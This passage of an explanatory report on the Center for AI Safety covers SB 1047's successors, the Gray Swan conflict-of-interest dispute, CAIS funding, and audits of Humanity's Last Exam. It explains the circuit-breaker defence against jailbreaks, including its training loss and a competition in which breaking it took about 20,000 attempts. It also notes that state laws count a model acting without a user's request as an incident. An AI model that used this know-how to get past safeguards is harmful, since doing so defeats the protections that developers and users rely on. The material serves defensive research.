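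The third reason is the least convincing argument for a veto. Nobody had good evidence about models that did not exist yet, and the bill's tests and incident reports would have produced some. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that Newsom enlisted AI experts on the same day to advise the state on safeguards.

### What survived

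Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, a milder bill that Newsom signed. It kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but imposed most duties only on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller companies that reach the threshold have to publish only a basic report on each model, according to a later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
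|---|---|---|
| Financial test | $100 million in training compute | $500 million in annual revenue for most duties |
| Main harm threshold | Mass casualties or $500 million | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion |
| Safety plan | Required, with a duty of reasonable care | Required, with no set standard for its content |
| Ability to shut down | Required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Every year | None |
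| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |
| CalCompute | Planning group | Planning group |

SB 53 mainly requires companies to disclose how they manage risk, whereas SB 1047 would also have made them liable for managing it badly. Anthropic supported SB 53. The co-sponsor Encode, formerly Encode Justice, told CalMatters that the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments (*Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*). Wiener had lacked such co-operation a year earlier.

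New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, brings back SB 1047's 72-hour deadline for incident reports. According to the San Francisco Public Press in 2025, the New York bill also covered incidents that raised the risk of critical harm without causing any, such as the theft of a model or a model acting without a user's request. SB 1047 defined incidents very similarly. Illinois brought back the audits with SB 315, signed in July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits, starting in 2028.

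CAIS did not sponsor SB 53. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the sponsors as Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and a newer group, the Secure AI Project. CAIS covered the bill's passage in its newsletter under the title *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. It has no known formal role in the New York or Illinois law. Its influence on the later laws therefore seems to have come mainly through SB 1047, from which legislators got a worked-out set of provisions and learned which ones companies would fight hardest.

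## Gray Swan and the criticism of mixing research with advocacy

In July 2024, while SB 1047 was before the California Assembly, critics said Hendrycks stood to profit from it because he had co-founded and partly owned Gray Swan, which sells tools for testing and protecting AI models. Within days he agreed to give up his stake, but the dispute raised a wider question about whether an organisation can measure the dangers of AI and also campaign for laws against them.

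### From circuit breakers to a company

In June 2024, Andy Zou, Hendrycks and eight colleagues published a method called circuit breakers, meant to stop harmful answers even when a user gets past a model's refusals. The method responds to what the model is starting to produce rather than to how the user phrased the request.

Like RMU, the unlearning method released with WMDP, circuit breakers change the long lists of numbers that represent text inside a model. Training minimises a loss of this form:

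L = a · max(0, cos(h_new, h_old)) + b · ‖h_new − h_old‖

Here h_old is a list in the original model and h_new is the matching list in the model being retrained. The part weighted by a applies to harmful text, and the part weighted by b applies to ordinary text, where it discourages any change. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose a piece of harmful text has the list (3, 4) in the original model. If the retrained model gives it (4, 3), the cosine between the two lists is 24/25, or 0.96, and training keeps lowering it. At (4, −3) the cosine is 0 and training stops lowering it. RMU instead moves the lists for all hazardous text towards one random direction. With either method, the later layers cannot use the resulting numbers, so a harmful answer tends to turn into nonsense.

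The work built on representation engineering, the study and control of a model's internal representations. Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* describes a 2023 fellowship that Hendrycks held for research in this area. Zou, Hendrycks, and Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson of Carnegie Mellon University, four of the ten authors, were also founders of Gray Swan. The team tested circuit breakers on HarmBench, which Zou and Hendrycks had helped to create. Some of the same people had therefore built the test, the defence and the company that would sell such defences. HarmBench's behaviours and judge are public, so a competitor can at least repeat the measurement.

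In its review of 2024, CAIS reported that breaking through a model trained with circuit breakers took about 20,000 attempts in a prize competition. If only the last attempt worked, the success rate was 0.005%. A company that monitors its users could block most attackers long before they tried 20,000 times. But someone who has downloaded a model can try as often as they like, and software can automate the attempts. The figure also depends on how skilled the contestants were and how many of them focused on that model, so it can't be compared with a success rate on HarmBench.

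### The accusation

Gray Swan launched publicly on 16 July 2024 with two products, Shade, which automates the testing of models, and Cygnet, a language model with built-in protections. Three days later Pirate Wires published an article on Hendrycks's possible conflict of interest. Its argument runs as follows:

1. Senator Wiener asked CAIS about AI regulation. CAIS set up its Action Fund, which co-sponsored SB 1047 and, in the article's view, effectively wrote it.
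2. Hendrycks was closely involved throughout and publicly campaigned for the bill.
3. The bill would make developers test their models and submit to outside audits, which would create a market for compliance tools.
4. Gray Swan's products were well placed to serve that market.
5. As a co-founder, Hendrycks could therefore make money from a law he had helped to write. If Gray Swan's tools became the accepted way to show that a model was safe, he would also gain power over the rest of the industry.

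Hendrycks had already replied to similar suggestions online. He said the bill's audits were like those done by the accounting firm PwC and would check whether a company had done what it claimed to have done, not whether its testing was good enough. He added that Gray Swan had no intention of offering such audits, and that as an adviser he was not involved in any work of that kind.

Pirate Wires called these comments "unclear at best, disingenuous at worst". It argued that an accounting firm can only audit test results that somebody has collected, and that a tool like Shade could collect them. It also pointed out that Gray Swan's website listed Hendrycks as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor", a bigger role than "advisor" suggests.

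### How well the argument holds up

CAIS's and Hendrycks's involvement in SB 1047 is well documented, though accounts differ on how much of the text they wrote. The claims about money are less certain.

Hendrycks was largely right about the audits. The final bill required an outside auditor to check whether a developer had met its requirements, which is closer to an accountant's work than to attacking the model. But one requirement was to take reasonable care, so an auditor might have had to consider whether weak testing met that standard.

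But his reply about audits did not address the rest of the bill, and on this point Pirate Wires had the stronger argument. The bill also required developers to test for critical harm and add safeguards before release. Those duties were much closer than auditing to what Gray Swan sold. A developer could have bought Shade to run its tests and hired an unrelated firm to audit them.

The market would have had few customers, since by Wiener's account even the largest existing models fell well short of the bill's compute threshold. The few companies likely to cross it had their own testing teams, and the bill let them do the testing themselves. Still, a few very rich customers could matter a great deal to a new company, and smaller developers might have copied whatever the largest ones used.

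Gray Swan also had business without the bill, including a contract worth about £129,000 from the British government for safeguards and for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Pirate Wires thought the company might use the contract to promote similar laws in Britain. But the contract is at least as good evidence that customers wanted such services without a law, which makes the bill less important to Gray Swan's prospects.

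A correction to the Pirate Wires article weakened the claim about power over the industry. The original version said that California's proposed Frontier Model Division could designate the outside auditors. The bill merely allowed third parties to do the audits, so Gray Swan would have had to compete for customers.

Hendrycks had a conflict of interest because he owned part of a company that sells model testing while promoting a bill that would require it. A conflict of interest exists when somebody's private interest could affect their judgement, even if their motives are good. None of this shows that he supported the bill for money. He had warned about catastrophic risks for years before Gray Swan existed, and a founder looking for profit could have chosen an easier route than a bill that most large AI companies opposed.

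The timing made the problem worse, because Hendrycks testified for the bill on 2 July, two weeks before Gray Swan's public launch. Legislators and the public could take his interest in the company into account only if they knew about it.

### The divestment

On 25 July, nine days after the launch, Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would divest his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser without equity. The company said it took no position on SB 1047, that its business did not depend on the bill, and that it would never be a compliance auditor. It also promised not to design products to satisfy the bill's auditing requirements. Like Hendrycks's earlier reply, that promise did not rule out selling tools for the bill's testing requirements.

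Gray Swan's statement does not include the stake's value. Astral Codex Ten wrote that Hendrycks had given away about $20 million in AI company equity in response to the accusations. According to a footnote correcting this, the $20 million was equity in xAI, which Hendrycks says he turned down, and the Gray Swan stake was worth far less. The $20 million figure therefore rests on Hendrycks's own account and is not what the dispute cost him.

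Divesting from Gray Swan removed Hendrycks's direct financial interest a month before the Assembly's final vote on SB 1047, but he remained connected to the company and to its other founders, who were his co-authors. The founders' political interests differed, however. In August 2024 one of them, Zico Kolter, joined the board of OpenAI, which opposed the bill.

### Who paid for CAIS

Critics could also point to ties other than Gray Swan. Pirate Wires described CAIS as closely associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. It said CAIS had received around $10 million in grants from Open Philanthropy, which Good Ventures funds.

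The total was higher, at $12,485,288. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (2022) records a grant of $5,160,000 and lists the three others that make up the sum. One of them, for $1,433,000, paid for the philosophy fellowship and for prizes at the NeurIPS conference. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* (2023) records another, for $4,025,729, awarded in April 2023. In October 2023 Open Philanthropy (2023) recommended the last, an "exit grant" of $1,866,559 meant to cover about a year of operations. So CAIS's largest known funder had arranged to stop supporting it several months before Wiener introduced SB 1047.

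Other amounts come from Grantable, a database that compiles grants from tax filings, from Cause IQ and, for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, from Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center for AI Safety, Action Fund*:

| Source of money | Date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures | From November 2022 | $12,485,288 | Mostly general support |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | 2023–2024 | $2,505,740 | "Sciences" |
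| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2024 | $1,000,000 | General support |
| Founders Pledge | By July 2024 | $909,000 | General support |
| Georgetown University | 2024 | $360,869 | Share of a larger research award |
| OpenAI's nonprofit | 2024 | $333,333 | Safety research |
| Manifold for Charity | 2024 | $190,000 | Removing hazardous knowledge from AI |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long worried about extinction from AI. Longterm Wiki lists the Action Fund as the recipient in one place and CAIS in another, so it is unclear whether the million dollars went to the charity or to its lobbying arm. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation mainly passes on money for other donors, so the original source of its grants is not visible.

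An organisation's donors are a poor guide to its positions. OpenAI gave CAIS a grant in the same year that it opposed CAIS's bill, and the grant equalled less than 5% of CAIS's operating budget.

The crypto exchange FTX, which went bankrupt in November 2022 amid a fraud scandal, was another large donor. According to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023), FTX transferred at least $6.5 million to CAIS in 2022. On 25 October 2023, the bankrupt company asked a Delaware court for a subpoena for information about the payments, as part of its search for assets transferred out before the collapse. FTX did not accuse CAIS of wrongdoing in the request.

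CAIS reported revenue of $6,660,060 for 2022, its first year, too little to include both the FTX money and the $5.16 million that Open Philanthropy awarded that November. Grantable places the Good Ventures payment in 2023. If that is right and CAIS counted the FTX transfers as revenue, FTX supplied about 98% of its income in 2022. CAIS ended the year with $5.9 million in assets, which would not have been enough to return the $6.5 million.

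### Advising AI companies

Hendrycks also advised some of the companies whose models CAIS tested and whose industry it wanted regulated. He became a safety adviser to xAI in 2023 for $1 a year and no equity. He told TIME that he expected Musk's resources to make xAI a leading company, and that he would rather be there to help make its systems safe. He still regarded competition between companies as the largest risk factor, and said he had raised this with Musk at their first meeting.

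In November 2024 he took a similar post at Scale AI, which labels training data for other companies' models. Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, quotes his joke that it paid 12 times as much as xAI, "namely $12 a year instead of $1". He again took no equity, and said that he and Scale AI had worked together on research and evaluations for the past year. He later advised Meta too.

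These terms gave Hendrycks almost no financial reason to favour the companies, but they gave him access to the companies' leaders and gave the companies an association with a well-known safety advocate. Goldman suggests that Scale AI may also have gained a connection to the incoming Trump administration, because Hendrycks was close to Musk. Astral Codex Ten supposes that Hendrycks deserves much of the credit for Musk's endorsement of SB 1047, which would make the xAI post useful to CAIS's campaign.

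Hendrycks had given up the company posts by 18 November 2026, when he appeared at the New York Times' DealBook Summit. The moderator said he had advised several AI companies until hours earlier (Constantin (2026), *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*). On the same day, CAIS launched a public statement against Anthropic, a competitor of xAI and Meta (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*). If he had kept the posts, critics could have said that he was attacking one company while helping its rivals. Because he left so late, they could still ask whether the campaign was planned while he was advising those rivals.

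### Financial interest

Besides the named critic in Pirate Wires, others have made the complaint about money more broadly. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, separately alleged that certain AI safety advocates were serving themselves or hidden billionaire backers. Zeff (2025) reports in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that safety groups called this an attempt to intimidate the industry's critics. The allegations concerned safety advocates in general, so they are not evidence about CAIS.

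The legal separation between CAIS and its Action Fund provides part of the answer. The fund's 2024 tax return, reproduced by Siviq, shows how quickly the lobbying side grew:

| Action Fund | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $718,870 | $3,577,153 |
| Total spending | $139,139 | $2,394,762 |
| Fees to outside lobbyists | $0 | $501,237 |
| Legal fees | $16,415 | $476,914 |

The outside lobbyists alone cost nearly as much as the roughly $510,000 that CAIS could have spent on lobbying that year. A campaign of this size therefore needed, in practice, a second organisation, which also meant that tax-deductible gifts to CAIS were not used to fund the campaign.

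Despite the separate accounts, Hendrycks was still the fund's unpaid president in 2024, and its board had only two voting members, one of whom it counted as independent. If the worry is that the head of a research group has an interest in a bill, it makes little difference which of his two organisations pays the lobbyists. Giving up equity and taking token salaries addresses that worry much more directly.

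Supporters of SB 1047 also complained that critics applied the standard to only one side. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist, wrote an article against the bill that Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress cited. Astral Codex Ten points out that neither the article nor their statements mentioned that Li had founded a billion-dollar AI company backed by Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that was fighting the bill. Her interest doesn't excuse Hendrycks's, but it does mean the legislature would have had few experts to consult if it had ignored everyone with a stake.

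### Choosing and framing results

Another objection would apply even if nobody at CAIS made money from its campaigns. An organisation that wants stricter laws has a reason to study the dangers most likely to alarm legislators, and to describe its results in the most alarming way. Pirate Wires did not raise this objection, but it deserves consideration because CAIS decides both what to measure and what to campaign for.

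Some evidence suggests that CAIS was selective in what it emphasized. Hendrycks cited WMDP in his testimony for SB 1047, although the benchmark cannot measure uplift. CAIS also seems to have overstated the British safety institute's use of HarmBench, and it kept citing the more favourable of the two polls on the bill.

All three examples come from testimony or publicity. CAIS's research papers are more careful, and some of their results are inconvenient for CAIS. "Safetywashing", for example, reports that Hendrycks's own benchmarks did poorly. If CAIS shaped its research to suit its campaigns, it would have had good reason to leave that result out.

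The usual reply to suspicions of bias is that CAIS publishes its datasets, so sceptics can rerun the tests. This is a strong safeguard against false scores, but a weaker one against bias in the choice of subject. Rerunning a test of knowledge related to biological weapons cannot show whether the researchers should have studied job losses instead. Outsiders also cannot fully check how WMDP's public questions relate to more dangerous knowledge, because the team kept the sensitive biology questions private, for good reason.

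### Trust in the measurements

Advocacy could also reduce trust in CAIS's research, even if the research is unbiased. People who dislike a campaign may dismiss an accurate measurement because of who made it. This is a particular risk for benchmarks, which are useful only if competing companies and people with opposing views accept their scores.

InfluenceWatch's *Center for AI Safety (CAIS)*, a profile from June 2024, shows how SB 1047 could change CAIS's image. It classifies CAIS as an "AI Regulation Advocacy Group", deals almost entirely with the bill, and mentions no benchmarks. It also says that CAIS's status as a charity is unclear, but Cause IQ lists a tax return that the IRS received in November 2023. A reader who knew CAIS only from this profile would have no reason to think of it as a research group, although the profile does not argue that CAIS's measurements are unreliable.

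The criticism does not seem to have deterred people from using the center's benchmarks so far. The US AI Safety Institute used HarmBench just after the fight over SB 1047, and xAI was still reporting WMDP scores in 2026. This evidence is limited, because Hendrycks advised xAI for most of that time, and engineers can keep using a convenient test even if politicians stop listening to the people who wrote it.

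The main argument for accepting this risk is that experts who see a serious danger have a duty to speak about it, a point Hendrycks touched on in his testimony for SB 1047. If researchers stayed silent to protect their reputation for neutrality, lawmakers would hear mainly from companies, which employ their own experts and lobbyists.

This is a persuasive reason to publish warnings and answer legislators' questions, but a weaker one for co-sponsoring a bill. Co-sponsors negotiate exemptions, choose allies and try to win votes, and expertise in testing models gives researchers no special authority on those matters. Researchers could leave that work to other organisations, as CAIS did with SB 53, though the sponsors would then have to find their technical advice elsewhere.

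## Humanity's Last Exam

In September 2024, the month Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, CAIS and the data-labelling company Scale AI publicly asked experts for the hardest questions they could write. They released Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) in January 2025 as a successor to MMLU, on which the best models were scoring above 90%. According to the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, the idea came from a conversation in which Elon Musk told Hendrycks that existing tests were too easy. Hendrycks became an adviser to Scale AI while it and CAIS were still assembling the questions.

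### Building a harder test

MMLU's questions came largely from free practice exams. CAIS and Scale AI paid for original questions for HLE, as the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) explain in their Nature paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. They offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, from a prize pool of $500,000. Anyone whose question was accepted could also become a co-author. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees.

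Each question had to pass three stages:

1. The submission platform put the question to several leading models, including GPT-4o and o1. A question with a written answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.
2. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the subject gave each of these questions one to three reviews and suggested improvements, which left about 6,000 candidates.
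3. The organisers and a group of expert reviewers approved the final set.

The first public version had 3,000 questions, according to Scale AI. CAIS and Scale AI then offered rewards for finding errors. They also looked for questions that a model could answer with a search engine but not without one, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online. The final version has 2,500 questions.

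Humanity's Last Exam also has a private set of questions. If a model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, the public ones were probably in its training data. A second private set came from thousands of late submissions.

About three-quarters of the questions require an exact answer. One is about how many pairs of tendons are supported by a small oval bone in the tissue near a hummingbird's tail. The answer is a single number, so it is easy to check, but finding it takes detailed knowledge of bird anatomy. The other questions are multiple-choice, with at least five options. About 14% of all questions include an image, and 41% are mathematical. CAIS classes HLE as a capability benchmark, which its rule against advancing capabilities permits.

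### Accuracy and calibration error

HLE's main score is accuracy. Another language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, compares each final answer with the reference answer and accepts equivalent forms, such as a fraction in place of a decimal.

The second score measures calibration. Each model gives a confidence from 0% to 100% with every answer. The scoring program groups answers with similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

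Calibration error = √( Σ (n_b / n) × (accuracy_b − confidence_b)² )

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, and n is the total number of answers. For example, a model might answer 100 questions, 80 with a stated confidence of 90% and 20 with a stated confidence of 50%. If it gets 8 of the 80 and 2 of the 20 right, its accuracy is 10% in both groups, so the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 80 and 40 points. The calibration error is √(0.8 × 0.8² + 0.2 × 0.4²) = √0.544, or about 74%. If the model got the same 10 questions right but its stated confidence was always 10%, the error would be zero.

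The Nature paper gives these results:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7 | 89 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1 | 84 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6 | 88 |
| o1 | 8.0 | 83 |
| DeepSeek R1 (text questions only) | 8.5 | 73 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (after release) | 7.8 | 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (after release) | 21.6 | 72 |
| GPT-5 (after release) | 25.3 | 50 |

The filter had used the first four models, so their scores were bound to be low. They still scored above zero because models do not always give the same answer to the same question and can guess some multiple-choice answers. The filter did not use DeepSeek R1 or Claude 4 Sonnet, and they scored about the same as o1, so the questions were hard for other models too.

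GPT-5's calibration error was 22 points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Greater accuracy can reduce the calibration error of a badly overconfident model, but GPT-5's accuracy was less than 4 points higher, so its stated confidence must also have been much lower.

Small changes in the set-up also affect accuracy. HLE's standard instructions ask for an explanation, an answer and a confidence score. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on a 30-billion-parameter model, found that asking instead for the final answer in a box raised accuracy by 6 to 7 points, mainly in mathematics, because the model had trained on answers in that format.

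### From 8% to over 60%

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025), the preprint that introduced the benchmark, said models could pass 50% by the end of 2025. Scores did rise quickly, but they are hard to compare because some models could search the web or run code and others could not.

| Date | Model | Score (%) | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Grok 4 Heavy | 44.4 | Yes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 25.3 | No |
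| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.9 | Not specified |
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | 54.0 | Not specified |
| May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.4 | No |
| About May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 64.7 | Not specified |
| Second half of 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.4 | Probably not |

There's AI For That's *Humanity's Last Exam* lists the scores that the developers of Grok, Opus 4.7 and Kimi reported for their own models. Gemini's score is from Scale AI's official leaderboard, as listed in Codesota's *Humanity's Last Exam*. The highest score in the table, 64.7% for Mythos Preview, is from LLM Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam*. The 61.4% for Opus 5.5 is from Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*, where Claude Fable 5.1 is second with 59.1%.

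Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* criticizes such lists for mixing results from the full test with results from its text-only part, and the official leaderboard for leaving out tools. Meta's Muse Spark scores 42.8% on one of these lists and 58.4% on another, probably because of tools or extra computing. A model with web access may also find the test's published answers, so scores with and without tools do not measure quite the same thing.

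Small differences in score mean little even when models are tested under the same conditions. Scale AI ranks one model above another only if their 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. With 2,500 questions and scores near 60%, the scores must differ by almost 4 points, so Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 would share a rank.

The subject scores are even less informative. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, analysed 29 models' answers to the text-only multiple-choice questions. HLE's eight subject labels explained only 3.5% of the variation in the main patterns of right and wrong answers. Models that did well in one subject generally did well in the others, so a high chemistry score is mostly a sign of a strong model. Sharma and colleagues also suspect that these questions separate the very best models poorly. Their analysis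 covers less than a quarter of the test, and the results may differ for questions with written answers.

Artificial Analysis has moved the full test to its "legacy" list. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the main index now uses HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions that models answer without tools.

### The first audit

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, was testing them on HLE when its staff noticed that some of the reference answers looked wrong. In July 2025 it published an audit of the text-only chemistry and biology questions, using AI searches of the scientific literature and checks by human experts. It concluded that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers, and it released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported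 that HLE's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and were not required to check it fully.

CAIS and Scale AI replied in a revised version of their paper. Before the release, they had asked students at leading American universities to solve 200 of the questions in full. They removed or rewrote questions with the kinds of faults the students found, then repeated the exercise with 200 others. From this they estimated that experts would dispute 15.4% of the public answers. Because the sample was 200 questions, the true figure could plausibly be between 10% and 20%.

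After FutureHouse's audit, the Humanity's Last Exam team ran a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions and estimated that about 18% were disputed. The rate rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure, if a single dissenting reviewer was enough to count a question as disputed. The team argued that this counting rule explained most of the difference, because one reviewer may not know of a decades-old paper that settles the matter.

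That is a reasonable argument for using several reviewers. Their other main defence is weaker. They say that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments and so have no published source, but HLE's answers are supposed to be unambiguous and easy to verify, and an outsider cannot verify a result recorded only in someone's laboratory notes. Even the lower estimate of 15.4% is more than twice the error rate that Gema and colleagues found in MMLU.

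*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of models' reasoning, later found a similar figure for physics questions. It closely reviewed 99 questions that needed several steps to solve and had an exact answer. In 16 of them, the reference answer was wrong or physically impossible. Others had more than one defensible answer. One question on metal fatigue depends on the maximum number of load cycles, for which engineers use either one million or ten million. The reference answer assumes ten million, so HLE marks a model wrong for using one million.

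### Why the filter collected wrong answers

FutureHouse blamed wrong reference answers in HLE on the practice of rewarding questions that models failed. A model can fail a question because the question is hard or because the reference answer is wrong, and an automatic filter cannot distinguish the two.

Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, and 50 of them have a wrong reference answer. The models correctly answer 80% of the 950 sound questions, so the filter discards 760 and keeps 190. The models almost never match a wrong reference answer, so the filter also keeps perhaps 49 of the 50 faulty questions. Of the 239 questions kept, 49 are faulty, so filtering alone has raised the error rate from 5% to about 21%.

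Better models raise the share of faulty questions. If they answered 95% of the sound questions correctly, only about 48 sound questions would remain alongside the 49 faulty ones, and about half of the test would be faulty.

HLE's filter let through about 13,000 of 70,000 attempts. If the contributor's answer was wrong in 3% of the attempts and all of these passed, they would make up 2,100 of the 13,000, or 16%. Human reviewers were supposed to catch them, but they mainly checked whether a question met the guidelines and did not have to verify the solution. The platform would also have rewarded an honest mistake, because it accepted a question when every model disagreed with the contributor's answer, and the contributor might win $5,000 for it.

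CAIS and Scale AI could have reduced the problem by having a second expert solve each surviving question without seeing the answer. This would have been slow and expensive for 13,000 questions, many of which only a few specialists could solve, but more manageable for the final 2,500.

### HLE-Verified

In February 2026 researchers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba published a repaired version of the whole test. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, first had outside experts check each question, its answer and the written explanation. Several leading models also attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts then decided which questions were sound. Where a fault looked fixable, two teams independently proposed corrections, and the in-house experts chose or combined them. The 2,500 questions ended up in three groups:

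| Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|
| Accepted without changes | 668 |
| Corrected | 1,143 |
| Uncertain | 689 |

Only 27% of the questions passed unchanged, but not all of the other 73% had wrong answers. Many of the corrections affected only the explanation, which is not scored. The uncertain group includes questions that Zhai and colleagues lacked the expertise to judge.

The models' scores allow a better estimate. Zhai and colleagues tested eight models on the original and corrected versions of the text-only questions, and their main table gives results for seven. Four of these were:

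| Model | All questions, before → after (%) | Questions with a corrected problem or answer, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 → 48.2 | 19.0 → 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 → 46.8 | 20.0 → 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 → 43.3 | 14.4 → 52.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 → 29.0 | 8.3 → 43.1 |

GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the corrected questions and 10.0 points overall. If its results on the other questions stayed the same, the corrected ones made up about 10.0/38.0, or 26%, of the test. The same calculation gives 26% for the other three models in the table. That share is close to CAIS's single-reviewer estimate for the health-related subjects and well above its 15.4% for the whole test, although some of the corrections dealt with formatting or missing information.

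After the corrections, the models did better on the repaired questions than on the rest of the test. This was because many of these questions had passed the filter because their listed answers were wrong, so they were never especially hard. However, Zhai and colleagues also used models to suggest corrections, which may have moved some answers towards what models tend to produce. Alibaba develops the Qwen models and has an interest in the scores, but its model gained about as much as its competitors' models.

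GPT-5.2's calibration error also fell from 63% to 28% on the repaired questions. The original test had marked many of the model's confident, correct answers wrong, which made it look more overconfident than it was.

The order of the seven models stayed almost the same, so the faults damaged HLE less as a ranking of models than as a measure of how much they know. The faults also lower the highest score a model can reach. If 26% of the questions were faulty and the best models still got a fifth of those right, a model that answered every other question correctly would score about 79%, so a score of 61% or 65% is closer to the maximum than it appears.

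The Nature paper came out a month before HLE-Verified, so its defence of the answers addresses FutureHouse's audit. It promises a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling, which would correct errors, add new questions and give researchers a benchmark to use when the original can no longer separate the best models.

### Two measures for a wider public

A high score on HLE would show expert-level performance on academic questions with definite answers, but the Nature paper cautions that it would not by itself suggest that a model can do independent research. In October 2025 CAIS published two other measures, one of how much paid work AI can do and one of how far it is from matching a person.

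The Remote Labor Index, another joint project with Scale AI, consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video production and game development. An AI agent receives the same brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work in place of the freelancer's. The main score is the share of projects that pass. At launch, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%, or six projects.

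"A Definition of AGI", by Hendrycks and many co-authors, defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, memory and visual processing, and weights each at 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

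GPT-5 took all three tests in 2025, with very different results:

| Measure | What it counts | GPT-5's score |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Correct answers to 2,500 academic questions | 25.3% |
| Remote Labor Index | Acceptable results on 240 freelance projects | 1.7% |
| "A Definition of AGI" | Points across ten mental abilities | 57% |

The Remote Labor Index is the easiest of the three to interpret, because a client either would or would not accept the work. It is also the strictest, since an agent that completes nine-tenths of a project gets no credit. Scores could therefore stay low for some time and then rise quickly as agents learn to fix their last few mistakes. The benchmark is expensive to run because people have to inspect every result. Small differences in score, such as the two projects by which GPT-5 trailed Manus, mean little.

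The AGI score gives credit for partial progress, but its percentage depends heavily on giving each ability equal weight. A system that could not remember anything from one day to the next could still score 90%, although it would be unable to do most jobs. GPT-5's 57% therefore does not mean that developers had done 57% of the work needed to reach AGI, or that the remaining work would take about as long.

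### Headlines and policy

CAIS and Scale AI wanted HLE to give scientists and policymakers a common reference point for AI progress. Within months of its release, Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index, an annual report written partly for policymakers, cited HLE as one of the harder benchmarks that researchers had developed as older ones became saturated.

The press mostly used HLE as evidence of what AI could not do. When the Nature paper appeared in January 2026, the University of Sydney published *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, a commentary by Riemer and Peter (2026). The highest score in the Nature paper was GPT-5's 25.3%, but newer models had already surpassed it. Zhai and colleagues measured 40.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, released the previous November. In June, *AI has passed the test but not the exam*, a Digital Journal article by Sandle (2026), also used HLE this way, although Claude Mythos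 Preview had by then reached 64.7%.

HLE has no pass mark, so "passing" and "failing" have no fixed meaning. Its questions cover more than a hundred subjects, so no single person could answer most of them. The name "Humanity's Last Exam" encouraged headlines about models passing or failing by suggesting that a model with a high score would need no further tests. The name was dropped from the title of the Nature paper, which uses "HLE" almost throughout.

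In November 2026, Google DeepMind published a benchmark of easy questions whose name plays on Humanity's Last Exam. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 prompts that people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to answer four related prompts correctly over repeated attempts. Most of the remaining mistakes involved images, and more reasoning time helped much less with these than with text.

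## From "Superintelligence Strategy" to the call for a pause

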